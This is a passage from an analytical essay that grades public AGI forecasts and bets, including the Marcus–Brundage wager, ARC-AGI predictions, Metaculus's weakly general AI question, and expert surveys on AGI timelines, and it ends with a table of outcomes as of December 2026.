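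Forecasters on the website Metaculus were far less confident. In January 2025, 54 people had forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, and their combined forecast was a 17% chance for Brundage. On a linked question, the forecast was a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. So the same community expected Marcus to win his bet with Brundage but lose one much like the bet that Musk ignored. Most of the difference is because the Brundage bet has an earlier deadline and includes prize-winning books.

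In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus still listed avoiding invented facts and writing Pulitzer-worthy novels among the things machines struggle with. Both are fair points about his ten tasks, but winning on them would not vindicate his forecast for 2029, which was mostly about ordinary abilities.

### A low score read as a long distance

In the spring of 2025, posts on a discussion forum proposed ARC-AGI-2, and later ARC-AGI-3, as the best gauge of how far away AGI was. OpenAI's o3 had just scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which people could solve without training. The posts said that a pass would not show that a system was an AGI, but that failure showed it wasn't. They went on to make several predictions:

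- At least one well-known date for AGI would pass before any system solved ARC-AGI-2.
- In two years, models would be somewhat better, but only somewhat.
- There would be no AGI on 1 January 2030, and it would still not be imminent.

The first prediction came true, because Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any person had not been met by the end of 2025. The second failed by the posts' own preferred measure, on which the best score rose from 3% to more than 92% in fifteen months. One reader had replied at the time that models might suddenly learn to solve the puzzles within a generation or two, as had happened with many benchmarks. The third prediction is still unresolved.

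The posts were right that o3 lacked something, but the size of the gap did not predict how long it would last, as was also true of the first scores on ARC-AGI-3. The measure also provided no further information once a system passed, like Donkers's rule for ARC-AGI-3.

### Four tests in one question

Metaculus has long asked when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI". To avoid arguing about the word, the question defines it as a single system that can do four things:

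| Requirement | Nearest result |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed shorter tests; the Loebner contest has stopped running |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge | Specially trained language models had done so by 2022 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data | GPT-4 scored well above that level in 2023, but nobody can show that it had seen so few exams |
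| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Specialised programs have explored them, with far more play |

The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game, which rules out simply joining four separate programs. Taken separately, the Winograd requirement has been met, the ability behind the exam requirement clearly exists, and the Turing test requirement is close to being met. The game requirement is the most clearly unmet. A hundred hours at 60 frames a second is about 22 million frames, and Go-Explore, a program that mastered the game, used more than a billion.

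In early 2024 the forecasters' median date was in 2026. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions about AGI showed August 2028. The date had slipped by more than two years while AI systems were passing one benchmark after another, though this does not necessarily mean that anyone had become more pessimistic about AI.

The question resolves only when the last requirement is met, so better mathematics or programming doesn't bring the date forward if the Atari game is the only requirement left. Somebody also has to run the tests and publish the results. Companies gain little from teaching their best models a game from 1984, and the required contest is no longer held.

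Time alone has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance each year that someone will announce such a system. The chance that nobody has done so after *t* years is 0.75ᵗ, which reaches one half after about 2.4 years. In January 2024, that forecaster's median date is the middle of 2026. If nobody has announced one by July 2026 and the forecaster still thinks the chance is 25% a year, the median becomes late 2028. The whole delay could therefore occur without any change in the forecaster's opinion about the rate.

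Over a longer period the dates moved the other way. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for Metaculus's weak and strong versions of AGI fell from about fifty years ahead to about five. The strong version also requires robotics, so the two dates shouldn't be mixed up, but secondhand lists often mix dates for different things. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists a Metaculus date of 2033 beside a median of 2040 from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues give 2047 for what appears to be the same survey.

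### What the surveys asked

Small changes in wording can shift a survey's answer by decades. In a survey that Yudkowsky cites, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 researchers who had presented at two leading AI conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave it an even chance within 44 years. Others were asked the same question about every *occupation*, and they gave it an even chance within 121 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should have been much closer. In the 2023 version of the survey, the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

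A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed the field for a report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. The panel did not ask when AGI would arrive. It received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics, and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed.

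Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, cites this result as a reason to doubt that AGI is near, and says that around three-quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI. The survey asked about "current approaches", which is broader than LLMs and could include methods for training them to reason. Someone who answered "unlikely" could still think the chance was one in four. The question also covered only one route to AGI, so someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2032 through a new idea. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field.

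In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for AGI dates. It had set up the panel in 2025 with roughly 340 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be graded, the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date was 2050.

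The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, a condition that summaries tend to omit. The institute first asked how likely such agreement was, and the median answer was 80%. The typical expert therefore saw roughly a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecasters' median date, on the same assumption, was 2047.

The panel's definition is demanding, which explains part of the gap between 2050 and dates like 2027. The experts may also be too cautious. In the institute's 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated AI on the olympiad and three other benchmarks, and the institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But most of those results concern tests, whereas the definition concerns professional work at a reasonable price, where progress has been slower.

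### Dates that came and went

Enthusiasts have also missed many deadlines. The 1956 Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field. Armstrong and colleagues found that the proposal for it was badly wrong about how soon machines would think, even though the people who wrote it knew more about the subject than anyone else. They also found no visible difference between the dates that experts and non-experts predicted for human-level AI.

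Musk's forecasting record is easy to follow because he keeps giving dates. In April 2024, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. On 31 August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The later claim is narrower because it leaves out physical work. Marcus offered a bet both times and got no reply.

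*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted very fast progress. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the forecasters judged a year later that progress had reached about two-thirds of the pace they had expected, and they moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Even that slower pace is fast, which counts against dismissing the scenario as fantasy.

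Progress on physical tasks has been especially slow. In the 2022 post *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, two sceptics bet that no more than one of several listed feats would be achieved by the end of 2025. Their list, which also appears in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, combined tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with two physical feats: a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at nearly human speed, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. No robot or car is known to have achieved either physical feat by the deadline.

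Forecasts about jobs have also done badly. Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, quotes Sam Altman as saying his side had been "roughly right on technological predictions" and "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects. Wolfe suspects the chief executives may have softened their warnings for commercial reasons. The economist David Autor thought they might simply have noticed that the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected.

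### How far to trust the record

| Forecast | Made | Stated chance | Outcome by December 2026 | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 80% on Winograd schemas within two years | by 2017 | "quite confident" | Right, by about a year | Exact date of the panel unknown |
| No dishwasher robot within two years | by 2017 | none | Apparently right | None known |
| AI able to win olympiad gold, 2022–2025 | 2022 | 2.3% to 16% | Happened, July 2025 | Open source; which deadline |
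| AI solves hardest olympiad problem, 2022–2025 | 2022 | 4% | Did not happen | How to pick the hardest |
| At most one feat on a list by end of 2025 | 2022 | none | Probably wrong | Depends on exact test terms |
| AI fails at least three of Marcus's five tasks in 2029 | 2022 | none | Open | "Single system" added in 2024 |
| AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 (Musk) | 2024 | "my guess" | Missed, by most accounts | "Smarter" undefined |
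| AI does eight of ten tasks by end of 2027 (Brundage) | 2024 | at least 91%, from the odds | Open | Proof task amended |
| A well-known AGI date passes before ARC-AGI-2 falls | 2025 | "suspect" | Right | Which dates count |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | running | median August 2028 | Open | Training data; defunct contest |

These ten forecasts are a poor sample of AI predictions. Bets and public predictions are remembered when a well-known person made them or the outcome was striking. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions. By September it had counted one success, the olympiad medal, in five settled cases. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so their low success rate is weak evidence of how accurate less prominent forecasters are.

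Christiano and Yudkowsky, the institute's tournament, the $500 bet, the two sceptics' list and the ledger all depend at least partly on that medal, so treating each as a separate failure of the sceptics counts one event five times. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field, and this overlap makes the shortage worse than a list of titles would suggest.

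Vague forecasts can't be counted. In October 2026, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its predictions for the next year with "AGI 2027". As Lee points out, it gives no definition, although the same report grades its old predictions fairly strictly. It scored the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. It requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that rule can't be applied to a forecast that states none.

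Forecasters can misjudge their own predictions. When Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to check the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. One remedy is to write two versions of each prediction. *Hurtling through 2026* set an easy and a hard standard for tasks such as making a computer game from a one-paragraph prompt. By the middle of the year, AI had probably met the easy standard but clearly not the hard one, which shows its ability more precisely than a single pass or fail would. However, two AI models did some of the grading, and a human panel would be more convincing.

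There are too few independent results to tell whether sceptics or enthusiasts forecast better overall, but the errors seem to depend on the kind of milestone. Forecasters have tended to predict dates that were too late for written tests with clear answers, and too early for milestones involving robots, jobs or anything they called AGI.

Hardly any of these forecasters said what a result would mean. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) argues that success on benchmarks is not general intelligence, and no score in the table contradicts that. Marcus and Brundage did agree beforehand that success on eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, so both would have to accept a win for Brundage as such evidence. Christiano said that an olympiad medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25%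 to about 40%. His forecast of the medal was settled at the olympiad in 2025, but nobody can check his estimate of its significance until 2040, and even then there will be only one case to judge it by.
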